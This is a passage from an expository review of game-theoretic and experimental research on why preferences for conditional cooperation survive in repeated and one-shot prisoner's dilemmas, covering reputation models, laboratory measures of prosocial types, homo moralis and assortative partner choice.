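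| From 1/3 to just under 1/2 | Some cooperate | 11x − 1 | 16x − 2 | 5x − 1 |
| Below 1/3 | All defect | 1 + 5x | 2 + 4x | 1 − x |

Under Holdahl and Wu's growth rule, a population that starts with 60 per cent reciprocators has 53 per cent after one generation and 46 per cent after two. By then some selfish players cheat in round one. After two more generations, the share of reciprocators is just under one third (33 per cent), and all selfish players cheat in round one. Reciprocators who followed their rule mechanically would eventually die out. Conditional cooperators with b = 3 can sustain the same pattern of play, but they would stop opening with goods once their share fell below one seventh. Their share would settle at just under 14 per cent, close to the 15 per cent that remained in the one-shot sequential game.

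More rounds slow this decline. In a game of ten rounds, both types can gain 3 in each of the first nine, so the last round is a smaller part of the total payoff. When 60 per cent of players are reciprocators, they average 28.8 and selfish players average 30.4. The reciprocators' share then takes eight generations to fall below one half, instead of two. The threshold stays the same, because a selfish player in the second-last round faces the same choice as in the first round of the short game.

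In *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, Nachbar (1989) found a similar pattern among players with programmed strategies. In his simulations, defectors eventually exploit and extinguish cooperation, but partial cooperation can flourish for a long time first. He also attributes the success of cooperation in Robert Axelrod's simulation of competing strategies to Axelrod's restrictions on the available strategies, which created many cooperative equilibria and left no equilibrium of pure defection.

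In *Cooperation and Signaling with Uncertain Social Preferences*, Duffy and Muñoz-García (2013) also study a two-round dilemma, but only one player's preferences are in doubt. Everyone knows that the other player dislikes unequal outcomes enough to return cooperation. Her partner may be like her or may care little about fairness. In equilibrium, he cooperates in round one either way, so she learns nothing from his conduct. If she thought from the start that he was probably fair, she cooperates again in round two. A partner who cares little about fairness then cheats her, which Duffy and Muñoz-García call "backstabbing". Doubt about one player is enough to make such a partner cooperate in round one because the other player is known to return cooperation, so he gains if she still thinks he may be fair.

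Duffy and Muñoz-García show that under certain conditions the victim also gains more than if she had known the truth. If she had known, both would have defected twice and gained 2 each. Instead, she gains 3 and he gains 8. By her own utility, though, she is worse off. In the model, people with enough guilt to refrain from cheating dislike being behind at least as much as being ahead, so ending round two 5 behind lowers her utility by at least 2, to 1 at most. Selection depends on the gap between 3 and 8, not on her disappointment.

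### What keeps Guttman's reciprocators alive?

Kreps and colleagues assumed the uncertainty that supports cooperation in the finitely repeated dilemma. Guttman (1996), in *Rational actors, tit-for-tat types, and the evolution of cooperation*, tried to derive that uncertainty by putting rational players into an evolutionary model of the game. The model predicts relatively high voluntary cooperation in societies where people seldom move away.

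Guttman (2003) later defined the types by their preferences. In *Repeated interaction and the evolution of preferences for reciprocity*, randomly matched players play a finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. Opportunists care only about material payoffs, while reciprocators prefer joint cooperation to exploiting a partner. In the model's only evolutionary equilibrium, reciprocators cooperate throughout their careers, and opportunists cooperate until the last stage and then defect.

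People behave the same way in the two-round example, but in Guttman's model the reciprocators survive. By the imitation argument, hidden reciprocators could not survive while giving up a profit that the opportunists take. Guttman's players, however, reveal something about their types. In his paper on public goods, Guttman accepts that honest types can survive only if people show some signal that is correlated, however weakly, with their type, and he lists his 2003 model among those with such a signal. The model therefore drops the premise that types are hidden. Repetition explains why its opportunists behave well for most of their careers, but it does not by itself explain why the reciprocators survive.

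Guttman (2000) had concluded more broadly, in *On the evolutionary stability of preferences for reciprocity*, that such preferences can survive under a variety of conditions. Bisin and colleagues describe the 2000 and 2003 models as finitely repeated dilemmas with different forms of incomplete information, in which some share of reciprocators is generally stable. Incomplete information includes more than complete ignorance of a partner's type. A player who sees a faint, unreliable sign of her partner's type still has incomplete information, but the proof that selfish players do at least as well no longer applies to her.

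The public-goods paper also shows what happens without a signal. Its players are buyers and sellers who meet at random over long careers. A buyer decides whether to trust a seller, and a trusted seller decides whether to deliver a good or defective product. If a seller cheats, everyone eventually hears about it and stops buying from him.

Suppose that a seller sells continuously for 40 years at a rate of one product a year. Each product sells for 1, a good one costs him 0.5 to make and a defective one costs nothing, and news of cheating takes a year to spread. An honest seller earns 20 over his career. A patient opportunist earns 20.5 by being honest for 39 years and cheating in the last one, when the news can no longer hurt him. The honest share of the population therefore falls from one generation to the next until buyers no longer gain by trusting sellers. If a defective product costs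 a buyer as much as a good one benefits her, this happens when half of the sellers are honest. Trade then stops, and selection stops too because everyone earns nothing.

The one exception is when opportunists are impatient enough to cheat from the first day. They earn 1 in the year before the news gets round and nothing in the other 39, while honest sellers earn 20 in total. Honest sellers can then take over the population, if there are enough of them at the start for buyers to trust anyone. An opportunist could earn more by copying an honest seller, but he gives later years less weight, whereas selection in this model depends on total earnings over a career. The imitation argument therefore works only if selfish players maximise the same quantity that selection depends on.

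This probably helps few honest people in practice. In the example, an opportunist would cheat at once only if he discounted the future by at least about 69 per cent a year. At a more ordinary rate of 5 per cent, he would do so only if making a good product cost him more than 95 per cent of what he received for it. Guttman himself considers the patient opportunist much more realistic than the impatient one.

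Parents might also keep up the supply of reciprocators. In *Families, Markets and Self-Enforcing Reciprocity Norms*, Guttman (2001) treats children as an investment in old-age support. Parents try to teach them reciprocity because grateful children take better care of their parents. This produces a core of real reciprocators, whom opportunists mimic to find trading partners.

Bisin and colleagues go further and let parents value cooperation for its own sake. In their model, parents judge a child's life by their own preferences and spend effort on passing those preferences on. If they fail, the child copies a random member of society. Parents whose preferences are in the minority have a reason to try harder, because a child who copies someone at random is unlikely to pick up those preferences. Cooperative preferences can then persist in a one-shot dilemma with hidden types, even though they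 bring lower material payoffs. The imitation argument still holds, since the selfish still earn at least as much as cooperators, but earnings no longer decide which preferences spread.

### Can partners learn what each other is like?

Repeated play could help cooperators more directly if it showed people whom they were dealing with, but in the two-round example the selfish hide their type until it is too late to respond. Heller (2014) shows in *Three Steps Ahead* that a population can behave quite differently when people sometimes see a partner's character beforehand. Players in his model differ in foresight, and none has a taste for cooperation. They play a repeated dilemma of uncertain length and learn when it will end only shortly before it does, some one round ahead and others three.

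Far-sighted players defect in the second-last round, while short-sighted players are still cooperating. The short-sighted can survive because each player has some chance of seeing how much foresight the other has. A far-sighted player who recognises another far-sighted player stops cooperating a round earlier than he would with a short-sighted one, so a reputation for being short-sighted gets a player an extra round of cooperation. If the chance of recognition is neither too low nor too high, the two types coexist and do equally well. If it is close to zero, the reputation brings too little benefit for the short-sighted to survive, and if it is close to one, players compete to defect ever earlier. Heller contrasts this with the tit-for-tat player of Kreps and colleagues, whose commitment nobody can see and who earns strictly less than an uncommitted player.

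In Dridi and Akçay's (2016) *Learning to cooperate*, players have no advance information about each other and learn by trial and error, without planning. Each player keeps a running score for cooperating and another for defecting. After every round she adds the reward she felt to the score of the action she took, and she usually chooses the action with the higher score. She inherits a taste for each of the dilemma's four outcomes, which sets how rewarding that outcome feels and can differ from its material payoff. Material payoffs over the whole game determine which tastes spread.

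A pair can settle into a fixed pattern, such as steady mutual cooperation, only if both players find it rewarding. A player who enjoys mutual cooperation but hates being cheated will gradually stop cooperating if her partner keeps defecting, because each attempt leaves her with a bad experience. Such a partner therefore cannot exploit her for long, but one who also enjoys mutual cooperation can settle into it with her. She doesn't need to work out her partner's preferences, because her habits adjust to his behavior. The early rounds matter most, since players learn more slowly as the game goes on.

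Dridi and Akçay find that these conditional tastes tend to be evolutionarily stable. Rewards that depend purely on the partner's welfare evolve only under special combinations of parameters. Selfish tastes that always lead to defection also succeed, so learning does not guarantee that a population becomes cooperative.

Cooperative preferences have a chance to succeed here that they lack in the models of Kreps and Guttman, because a selfish learner cannot decide to pose as a cooperator. He repeats whatever has felt good, so if cheating feels good, he keeps cheating and his partner soon learns to stop sending goods. A selfish player who could plan ahead would avoid this by sending goods for as long as his partner's habit of cooperating was worth more to him than the gain from cheating once. If he knew which round was the last, he could cheat then, when it would be too late for his partner to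 learn to stop cooperating.

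## Do people in experiments show such preferences in repeated games?

In a repeated game, people who enjoy cooperating and people who only fear losing a partner can behave alike. Experimenters therefore often measure preferences in a game that people play once, where nobody has a partner to lose, and then watch the same people play a repeated game.

### Measuring preferences in a single game

The standard method dates from *Are people conditionally cooperative?* by Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001). It uses a public goods game, which is a prisoner's dilemma for more than two players. Four people each have 20 tokens, which they can keep or put into a common project. Every token in the project pays each of the four 0.4 tokens. Contributing a token therefore costs the giver 0.6 tokens, while the group gets 1.6 in total.

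Each person first chose a single contribution, then filled in a table showing how much she would give for every average contribution the other three might make, from 0 to 20. In each group, one member chosen at random contributed according to her table, and the others contributed the single amounts they had chosen. Any table entry could affect real earnings, so people had a reason to take the table seriously. They also knew they would play only once, so nobody could gain a reputation by promising to match what others gave.

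Of the 44 students in Zurich who took part, 22 were conditional cooperators, who gave more when the others gave more. Thirteen gave nothing, however much the others gave. Six roughly matched the others up to 10 tokens and then gave less and less, and the remaining three fitted none of these patterns. Only four people matched the others exactly. Most of the conditional cooperators gave somewhat less than the others did, and Fischbacher and colleagues think this helps explain why contributions decline in almost all repeated public goods experiments. Giving can collapse even if people's preferences stay the same, because each person gives a little less than the average, which lowers the average that everyone responds to next.

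Later experiments have mostly confirmed the pattern. Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional cooperation*, pooled 17 replications with more than 7,000 individual observations. Conditional cooperation was the most common pattern and free riding was frequent, but very few people gave a fixed positive amount whatever the others did. In Russia, Herrmann and Thöni found about the same share of conditional cooperators as Fischbacher and colleagues, but a different mix of the other types. Some apparent conditional cooperators may have misunderstood the game. In two small experiments, people matched computers' contributions about as often as people in earlier studies had matched other people's, even though they probably had no wish to be fair to a computer.

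Other experimenters use the sequential dilemma, which is closer to the models in the earlier sections. They ask each person what she would do as second mover if the first mover cooperated, and what she would do if he defected. Someone who returns cooperation has a b of at least that game's T − R. If the gain from cheating were larger, the same person might cheat, and the experimenters would count her as selfish.

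Baader, Gächter and colleagues tested this with eight sequential dilemmas in *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation* (2022). Few second movers were conditional cooperators in all eight, and most changed strategy between games. They returned cooperation more often when they would gain less by cheating, as people with a fixed b would. But they also returned it more often when the first mover would lose more from being cheated. A fixed b can't explain that, because in the models the first mover's loss doesn't affect the second mover's utility. The models therefore simplify by dividing people into two fixed types, and a measured share of conditional cooperators is specific to the payoffs used to measure it.

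### Sorting people by their preferences

In a 2018 survey, Dal Bó and Fréchette noted that altruistic and trusting tendencies seemed to play no important role in indefinitely repeated games. Kölle, Quercia and Tripodi (2025), in *Social preferences under the shadow of the future*, suspected that earlier studies had missed an effect because they only compared individuals' preferences with their conduct. When a game is repeated, a selfish person may cooperate for profit, and someone who likes cooperating may defect because she expects her partner to. The researchers therefore changed who played with whom. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to choose a convenient analysis afterwards.

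The participants were 1,074 students in Cologne and Bonn. The payoffs were T = €25, R = €15, P = €10 and S = €0. Everyone first made decisions for both roles in a single sequential dilemma. Kölle and colleagues classed the 44 per cent who returned cooperation as prosocial and the other 56 per cent as selfish. The prosocial group comprised the 40 per cent of all participants who were conditional cooperators and the 4 per cent who cooperated whatever the first mover did.

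In the main experiment, the experimenters then formed groups of about ten people. Some groups were all prosocial, some were all selfish, and some were mixed, with about half of each type on average. Each person played twenty repeated games of the simultaneous dilemma, each with a partner drawn at random from her group. After every round, the game continued with probability 0.6. With these payoffs, purely selfish players need a continuation probability of at least 0.67 to sustain cooperation, so in equilibrium they would all defect.

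Before the repeated games, the experimenters told the prosocial groups that every member had chosen to return cooperation, and the selfish groups that every member had chosen to defect. They told the mixed groups that some members had made each choice. During the single game, people knew that their decisions would affect whom they met later, but not how, so they had little reason to pretend.

Kölle and colleagues also ran a version in which they said nothing about the groups, and another with a continuation probability of 0.8, high enough for selfish players to sustain cooperation. The table gives the share of people who cooperated in the first round of a game, averaged over all twenty games:

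| Continuation probability | Told about the group? | Prosocial groups | Mixed groups | Selfish groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Yes | 72% | 35% | 18% |
| 0.6 | No | 68% | 46% | 22% |
| 0.8 | Yes | 85% | 67% | 40% |

Prosocial groups cooperated far more than selfish ones in every version, and experience did not remove the difference. In the main experiment, the prosocial groups' cooperation rate fell from 81 per cent in the first game to an average of 66 per cent over the last ten, while the selfish groups' rate fell from 27 to 11 per cent. In a longer version with forty games, the rates over the last twenty were 61 per cent for prosocial groups and 22 per cent for selfish ones.

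The two types scored almost the same on an intelligence test, so skill at working out the game does not explain why the prosocial groups cooperated more. Prosocial people were, however, more willing to follow a rule that cost them money. When the experimenters asked people to put 50 balls into the worse-paid of two urns, prosocial people put in 23 on average and selfish people 15.

Kölle and colleagues conclude that preferences have a robust effect on repeated cooperation, even where self-interest could sustain it. Their results show that self-interest matters too. When the continuation probability rose from 0.6 to 0.8, cooperation in selfish groups more than doubled, while the smaller rise in prosocial groups could have been due to chance. They cite an experiment by Reuben and Suetens in which players could choose differently depending on whether the current round was the last. Cooperation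 dropped sharply in the last round, so much of the earlier cooperation must have been strategic.

Mixed groups did worse than they had to. A person who returns cooperation in the single game must have a b of at least 10. Suppose her b is exactly 10 and she plans to cooperate until her partner defects. If her partner has the same plan, she expects a total utility of 62.5, compared with 40 if she defects from the start. If her partner always defects, she expects 15, compared with 25 if she also defects from the start. So cooperating at first is worthwhile if at least 31 per cent of her possible partners are like her, and the share was well above that in the typical mixed group.

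These groups began by cooperating 47 per cent of the time, roughly in line with their share of prosocial members, but averaged only 29 per cent over the last ten games. Kölle and colleagues estimate that always defecting accounted for 68 per cent of the groups' play, although only about half the members were selfish. Many prosocial people had apparently stopped cooperating, which also fits the theory, since universal defection is another equilibrium.

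Telling people the composition of their group did not significantly change how often any of the three kinds of group cooperated. The differences between the kinds of group appeared in the first game even when nobody had this information, perhaps because prosocial people were more willing to try cooperating and then met partners who responded well.

### Reputation and other motives

In the reputation theory of Kreps and colleagues, selfish people cooperate because they believe their partner may be a tit-for-tat player. Andreoni and Miller (1993) tested this theory in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*. They controlled whether people could build a reputation and varied the chance that a partner was a computer playing tit-for-tat. People cooperated more when they thought they were more likely to face such a computer, as the theory predicts.

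The results strongly supported the theory, but Andreoni and Miller also found signs of what they called "homemade altruism", a natural tendency to cooperate that people brought to the laboratory. They suggest that people's beliefs about how often an opponent was altruistic may have been accurate. If so, selfish people have good reason to be unsure whether an opponent is altruistic, as the theory requires.

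Reputation-building alone cannot explain later results. Cox, Jones and colleagues (2015), in *Revealed Reputations in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, let first movers see what their partners had done as second movers in an earlier experiment. Cooperation increased, whereas reputation-building alone implies that it should have unravelled, because selfish second movers should have had no reputation left to protect once their past conduct was exposed. First movers trusted partners with a cooperative record more, but did not trust those with a bad record less.

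Chakraborty, in *Motives Behind Cooperation in Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, separated people's possible motives for cooperating by shrinking the stakes during the game. In the main experiment, 90 students in Vancouver played eight games of five rounds, each with a new partner. For some students, all payoffs fell by a quarter after each round, and for the others by three quarters. Cheating a cooperator earned an extra 2 Canadian dollars in the first round. By the fifth round, it earned an extra 63 cents if the stakes fell slowly and less than one cent if they fell fast.

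This matters because some motives shrink with the stakes and others do not. An altruist who values part of her partner's payoff has less to care about when that payoff is small. But if someone gets a fixed satisfaction from cooperating, it can easily outweigh a gain of less than a cent. Chakraborty compared four motives, all of which allow people to be unsure what their partner will do:

| Motive | What is added to the player's own payoff | Prediction | Estimated share of people |
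|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation-building only | Nothing | No cooperation at all when stakes fall fast | 40–49% |
| Altruism | A fraction of the partner's payoff | No extra last-round cooperation when stakes fall fast | 6–20% |
| Duty | A fixed bonus for cooperating | With fast-falling stakes, first-round cooperators also cooperate in the last two rounds, even with defectors | 1–4% |
| Love of efficiency | A fixed bonus for mutual cooperation | More last-round cooperation when stakes fall fast, if the partner seems likely to cooperate | 36–45% |

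Love of efficiency is the conditional cooperator's preference from the earlier sections, and its bonus is b.

When the stakes fell fast, 23 per cent of people cooperated in the last round, compared with 12 per cent when they fell slowly. Reputation-building and altruism cannot explain this difference. A sense of duty could explain it, but people did not cooperate unconditionally. In the last two rounds with fast-falling stakes, they cooperated 61 per cent of the time if their partner had just cooperated and 12 per cent if their partner had just defected. Results were similar when another 132 students played under both conditions.

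People might also choose carelessly when less than a cent is at stake. Chakraborty's statistical model allows for this, but careless selfish players should still defect more often than they cooperate. When stakes fell quickly and both players had cooperated in the fourth round, people cooperated 93 per cent of the time in the fifth. The model predicts that selfish players who make mistakes would cooperate only 15 per cent of the time.

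The estimated share of people with each motive is less certain than the evidence that some people like mutual cooperation. The estimates come from fitting a model with four simple motives to the choices of 90 people, and they depend on assumptions about the players' beliefs and mistakes. In the least restricted version of the model, which fits best, 40 per cent of people are selfish, 36 per cent efficiency-seeking, 20 per cent altruistic and 4 per cent dutiful.

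Chakraborty estimates that b is only about half of T − R in the first round, which is a problem for the earlier models because they assume that b is larger than T − R. In the parcel game, b would then be 1, and a second mover with that preference would keep the goods. The typical efficiency-seeker would therefore return cooperation only after the stakes had fallen, from the second round if they fell fast and from the fourth if they fell slowly. Some people evidently have a stronger preference, since 44 per cent of Kölle and colleagues' participants returned cooperation even though cheating could have earned them €10 more.

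### Do successful preferences spread?

These experiments support the models' assumptions that people differ in how much they like mutual cooperation and that they respond to what they believe about their partners. The evolutionary models also assume that preferences with higher material payoffs become more common. None of the experiments tested this, because participants' earnings did not affect which preferences other people adopted.

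The experiments do show how large the payoff differences might be. Suppose half the members of a mixed group cooperate until their partner defects and the other half always defect. With Kölle and colleagues' payoffs and a continuation probability of 0.6, the selfish members would earn an average of €6.25 more per repeated game. In separate groups, prosocial members would earn €15 a round by cooperating steadily, while selfish members would earn €10 by defecting on each other. The prosocial members have this advantage only if someone sorts the groups, and the experimenters could do that only because participants had answered their questions without knowing how the answers would be used.

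Experiments cannot easily show where a liking for cooperation came from. *Explaining cooperation in the finitely repeated simultaneous and sequential prisoner's dilemma game* (2016) gives each player a private bonus for mutual cooperation, like b, and justifies it by arguing that human ancestors mostly dealt with people they would meet again. Mistaking a lasting relationship for a single meeting could lose them a valuable partner, while the opposite mistake would lead to only one bad exchange. A built-in liking for mutual cooperation would have protected them from the more harmful mistake.

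This argument works only if selfish people misjudge which relationships will last. One who could tell would cooperate in those and cheat in the others, and do at least as well as someone with a built-in liking for cooperation. The experiments show that many people now have such a liking, but not whether it spread because their ancestors made this mistake.

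## What if cooperators meet one another more often than by chance?

Kölle and colleagues got high rates of cooperation by putting people who liked to cooperate in the same group. Outside the laboratory, similar sorting can happen without anyone arranging it. People who grew up or trained together often share values, and they also deal with each other more than with strangers. Cooperators may therefore meet each other more often than by chance, even though nobody can tell who they are.

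### Measuring who meets whom

The index of assortativity, σ, measures this tendency. It is the chance that a cooperator's partner is a cooperator, minus the chance that a selfish player's partner is one. When matching is random, both chances equal x, so σ is 0. If people met only their own type, σ would be 1.

Alger and Weibull work out σ for brothers and sisters. Suppose that parents pair up regardless of type and that each child takes on the values of one parent, chosen by a coin toss. If cooperators are very rare, a cooperative child almost certainly has just one cooperative parent, so her brother has an even chance of being cooperative too. A selfish child's brother is almost certainly selfish. σ is the difference between the two children's chances of having a cooperative brother, which is one half, and it stays at one half when cooperators are common. The result is the same whether children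 get their values through genes or upbringing.

Assortativity can also arise among strangers, even if they don't know each other's values. Suppose a business ethics teacher persuades 40 of the 100 students in a class to adopt new values, which nobody outside the class holds, and each graduate has a 50% chance of going into business with a classmate. A given classmate of a student with the new values has a 39 in 99 chance of sharing them. Half of that is about 0.2, which is roughly the value of σ.

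In general, a cooperator meets another cooperator with probability σ + (1 − σ)x, and a selfish player meets one with probability (1 − σ)x. The table compares random matching with the siblings' σ in the simultaneous dilemma, when 60 people in 100 cooperate and the rest are selfish and defect:

| | σ = 0 | σ = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a cooperator meets a cooperator | 60% | 80% |
| Chance that a selfish player meets a cooperator | 60% | 30% |
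| Cooperator's average material payoff | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Selfish player's average material payoff | 3.4 | 2.2 |

Cooperators now earn more on average than selfish players, although their type is still hidden and everyone faces the same material incentives. The imitation argument fails because the two types no longer meet cooperators equally often. A selfish player who copied a cooperator's conduct would still meet cooperators only 30 per cent of the time, and would earn 0.9 on average.

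If σ is at least one half, people who always cooperate increase their share of the population relative to people who always defect, however large or small that share is. If σ is below one third, their share always shrinks. In between, the two types can coexist. At σ = 0.4, for example, they do equally well when one third of the population cooperates. Conditional cooperators with b = 3 will keep cooperating if σ is at least one half, since each then has at least an even chance of meeting another.

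### The preference that keeps newcomers out

Alger and Weibull looked for the preference that does best at each level of assortativity. They found it in *homo moralis*, a type with the utility

u(a, a′) = (1 − κ)π(a, a′) + κπ(a, a).

Here a is her own action, a′ is her partner's, and π is her material payoff from the two actions. The first term is what she actually gains. The second is what she would gain if her partner acted as she does. This term reflects Immanuel Kant's principle that people should act only on rules they could want everyone to follow. The weight κ is her degree of morality. At κ = 0 she is selfish, and at κ = 1 she does whatever would be best if everybody did it, no matter what her partner does.

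Their main theorem is that the stable degree of morality equals the index of assortativity. To see why, suppose that a few newcomers choose a in a population where everybody else chooses a′. A newcomer meets a resident with probability 1 − σ and another newcomer with probability σ, so her average material payoff is

(1 − σ)π(a, a′) + σπ(a, a).

This is the utility of a resident with κ = σ. Such residents take the action that would give a newcomer the highest payoff, so newcomers can at best match them. If residents behave differently, some other action would give newcomers a higher payoff, and a type that always takes that action can invade.

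The theorem requires the moral residents to have a single best response to their own behaviour. Like any established type, they are safe only against newcomers who behave differently. The claim that other types are unstable covers only types that have just one way of behaving among themselves. It does not cover conditional cooperators in the simultaneous dilemma, because they may all cooperate or all defect. Morality also has no advantage when a player's payoff does not depend on what her partner does, because the right thing to do is then to maximise one's own payoff, which selfish people do anyway.

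If people can tell which interaction they are in, the theorem applies to each one separately. The same person may be quite moral within the family, where σ is high, and selfish in a large anonymous market. Alger and Weibull also consider people who can see which group a partner belongs to, though not what she wants. If new values arise in one group at a time, the stable degree of morality is positive towards one's own group and zero towards everyone else.

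### How much morality does the dilemma need?

Suppose first that traders must choose between sending goods and sending an empty box. If her partner sends goods, *homo moralis* gets a utility of 3 from sending goods too, because both terms equal R. If she cheats, the first term is T and the second is P, since two cheats would get 1 each. She therefore sends goods when

R ≥ (1 − κ)T + κP, or κ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P) = 1/2.

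If her partner sends an empty box, she values sending goods at 3κ and sending nothing at 1, so she sends goods when κ is at least one third. With these payoffs, anyone moral enough to return cooperation also cooperates with a cheat, so no degree of morality makes someone a conditional cooperator.

The threshold rises if traders can also leave the choice to chance. Suppose she cheats with probability d while her partner always sends goods. Her expected payoff rises from 3 to 3 + 2d. If both of them cheated with probability d, each would expect 3 − d − d². Her utility is therefore

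(1 − κ)(3 + 2d) + κ(3 − d − d²) = 3 + (2 − 3κ)d − κd².

When κ is below two thirds, occasional cheating raises her payoff above 3, so full cooperation requires κ of at least (T − R)/(R − S) = 2/3. At κ = 1/2, for example, always cheating and never cheating both give her 3, but cheating one time in ten gives her 3.045. Occasional cheating does proportionally less harm than constant cheating because two people who rarely cheat will hardly ever cheat each other at the same time.

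Since the stable κ equals σ, everyone always cooperates only if σ is at least two thirds. If σ is at or below (P − S)/(T − P) = 1/4, *homo moralis* with κ = σ always defects, as a selfish player would. Between these values she cooperates with probability (4σ − 1)/(1 + σ), which is two thirds for siblings. Siblings who always cooperated would do better than siblings who always defected, but people who occasionally defected could invade. The business graduates' σ of 0.2 is too low for any cooperation, so selfish people would do just as well among them.

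It is still largely unknown whether real people reason like *homo moralis*. Alger and Weibull cite an early experiment on the prisoner's dilemma by Bolle and Ockenfels (1990), in which individual moral standards explained behaviour better than altruism did.

### Who decides how people meet?

Alger and Weibull's model takes assortativity, σ, as given, but people who would gain from meeting others like themselves have a reason to seek them out. As Wang and Wu recount in *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2026), Jonathan Newton extended the model in 2017 by letting assortativity evolve too. He found that fully moral preferences, with κ = 1, can prevail if the people who hold them also match only with each other.

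This undermines the earlier result. In the dilemma, when σ is one quarter or less, residents with κ = σ defect and get 1, while a few newcomers who always cooperate and deal only with each other get 3. Residents with κ = σ are safe only against newcomers who have to accept the existing pattern of matching.

A society can also choose its σ politically, for example by segregating or integrating groups. In models by Nax and Rigos (2016) and by Wu (2017), a political process determines assortativity (cited in an earlier version of Wang and Wu's *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice*, 2025).

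The simultaneous dilemma gives an idea of how such a decision might go. More assortativity raises the average payoff of cooperators and lowers that of selfish players, so if people vote for whatever brings them the most, voting helps whichever type is already in the majority. If 60 in 100 are cooperators, the majority chooses σ = 1, so cooperators get 3 and selfish players get 1. Under Holdahl and Wu's growth rule, the share of cooperators then rises to 82 per cent in one generation. If only 40 in 100 are cooperators, the majority chooses random matching and the share of cooperators falls to 24 per cent.

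A leader who wanted the highest average payoff would have to choose between the current generation and the next. With 60 cooperators in 100 people, the average is 2.44 under random matching and only 2.2 under complete sorting, because a cooperator and a defector gain 5 between them, while a pair of cooperators gains 6 and a pair of defectors only 2. One generation later, the average is 2.64 with sorting and 2.13 without it, because sorting has made cooperators more common.

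With hidden types, the voters or the leader would need an indirect way to sort people, such as screening by an entry fee.

### When people choose their own partners

In Wang and Wu's model, people arrange their own matches, and nobody sets σ. A matching is stable if each pair plays an equilibrium, so that neither partner wants to act differently, and no two people would both gain by leaving their partners and playing some equilibrium with each other. Partners can toss a coin to decide who gets the better role. Wang and Wu call a preference dominant if the people who hold it earn at least as much as any rival type in every stable matching, whatever the shares of the two types.

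When preferences are visible, neither pure selfishness nor pure concern for the pair's total payoff is dominant in every game. Selfish people may get stuck in a poor equilibrium such as mutual defection. People who care only about the total avoid this problem, but they don't care how it is divided. If the best joint result gives one partner 8 and the other 2, a rival type that always insists on the 8 can exploit them.

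Two mixtures of these concerns are dominant in every game. "Morally constrained selfish" people want the pair to reach the highest possible total and, provided it does, as much as possible for themselves. "Parochial efficient" people also want the highest total when their partner is of their own type, but get no utility from dealing with anyone else.

In the simultaneous dilemma, visible conditional cooperators do equally well. Mutual cooperation gives each of them R + b, the highest utility she can get. If some of them were getting less, two of those could leave their partners and cooperate with each other, so in a stable matching they all earn 3. Since no pair can earn more than 6, no other type can average more than 3.

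When preferences are hidden, people see only public labels, though they know how common each type is among people with each label. An offer to cooperate may therefore attract types it isn't meant for. Wang and Wu count an offer as a threat to the existing matches only if the people it is meant for would still gain even if other types also accepted it and behaved badly.

Suppose that everyone behind a certain label is defecting. A fraction q of them have the same preference, and two of these people consider leaving their partners to cooperate with each other. Each fears that people of other types would accept the same offer and then cheat:

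| Preference | Utility from staying | Utility from leaving and cooperating | When she leaves and cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperator, b = 3 | 1 | 6q | If q is at least 1/2 |
| Parochial efficient | 2q | 6q | However small q is |

A conditional cooperator would like the new arrangement if q were above one sixth. But with b = 3 she cooperates in the simultaneous dilemma only if at least half of her possible partners will, so at a lower q she would defect and the agreement would collapse. For the parochial type, any chance of cooperating with her own kind is worth taking, because meetings with other types don't affect her utility, even if they cheat her.

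A cooperative type thus needs a stronger liking for its own kind when preferences are hidden. The 2025 version of the paper compares the parochial type with a milder one, which values the total payoff in every match and gets some extra utility from a partner of its own type. This milder liking is enough when types are visible, but Wang and Wu show that when types are hidden, it can fail in games where the best joint result is always unequal and in games where players who care about the total could still get stuck in an inferior equilibrium.

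A prisoner's dilemma belongs to the second class if a defector and a cooperator together gain less than two defectors. With the standard payoffs, they gain 5 and two defectors gain 2, so neither proof rules out the milder type. In the 2026 version, the morally constrained selfish type also loses its advantage in many games when preferences are hidden, and Wang and Wu prove that the parochial efficient type remains dominant.

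In a stable matching, selfish players cannot join the parochial cooperators and cheat them, because people pair up with others who have the same label, and every label that may include parochial types has the highest possible total payoff. Wang and Wu suggest informally how a population could reach such a matching. If everyone can see who accepts an offer and what they do afterwards, people's conduct gradually reveals their initially hidden preferences, at least in part, and the labels become more precise.

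The model compares payoffs only after this rematching has ended, so it leaves out what cooperators lose to cheats along the way. It also assumes that changing partners does not reduce anyone's payoff. If the search were long or changing partners did reduce payoffs, parochial cooperators might lose more during the search than they gain from the final matching.

Experiments support part of this theory. According to the 2025 version, most studies find that people cooperate more when they can choose their partners, because like-minded people can get together and protect themselves from outsiders. Evidence that people care about the total payoff is limited, but most experiments that looked for this preference matched people at random, so they could not show whether it is stronger towards partners people choose.

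### Small groups that stay apart for a while

Cooperators can also survive when groups form at random. *Carrot or Stick* (Herold, 2010) uses a "haystack model", named after John Maynard Smith's example of mice that live in separate haystacks all summer and mix when farmers clear the fields. Group members meet at random and cannot see each other's preferences, but they learn how their group tends to behave. After some time, preference types multiply according to their material payoffs and new groups form.

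Herold's game is not a prisoner's dilemma, because the second mover can pay to reward a friendly act or punish an unfriendly one. The same mechanism works in the parcel game, though. Suppose each group contains two second movers. First movers send goods if at least a third of the second movers in their group return them, so one conditional cooperator out of two is enough. A second mover's payoff then depends on the other second mover in the group:

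| The other second mover | Conditional cooperator gets | Selfish player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperator | 3 | 5 |
| Selfish | 3 | 1 |

In a group with one conditional cooperator and one selfish second mover, the selfish one does better. But first movers trust any group that includes a conditional cooperator, because one is enough to make trusting worthwhile. Conditional cooperators therefore always get 3, while selfish second movers average 1 + 4x, where x is the cooperators' share of the population. Cooperators gain share when x is below one half and lose it when x is above, so the two types end up equally common.

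First movers still cannot tell which second mover is the cooperator, but they respond to the mix of types in their group, to which each member contributes. The two types therefore receive different treatment on average, which the imitation argument rules out. In a large group, one person's type seldom changes whether first movers trust second movers, so the cooperators' advantage becomes very small.

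Herold likewise finds that people who reward cooperation survive only alongside selfish people. Punishers either take over the population or disappear. This is because rewarders give up the most when nearly everyone cooperates, whereas punishers then give up almost nothing because there is hardly anyone to punish. If both preferences are possible, rewarders can spread among selfish people and make more groups cooperative, which allows punishers to spread and eventually replace both of the other types.

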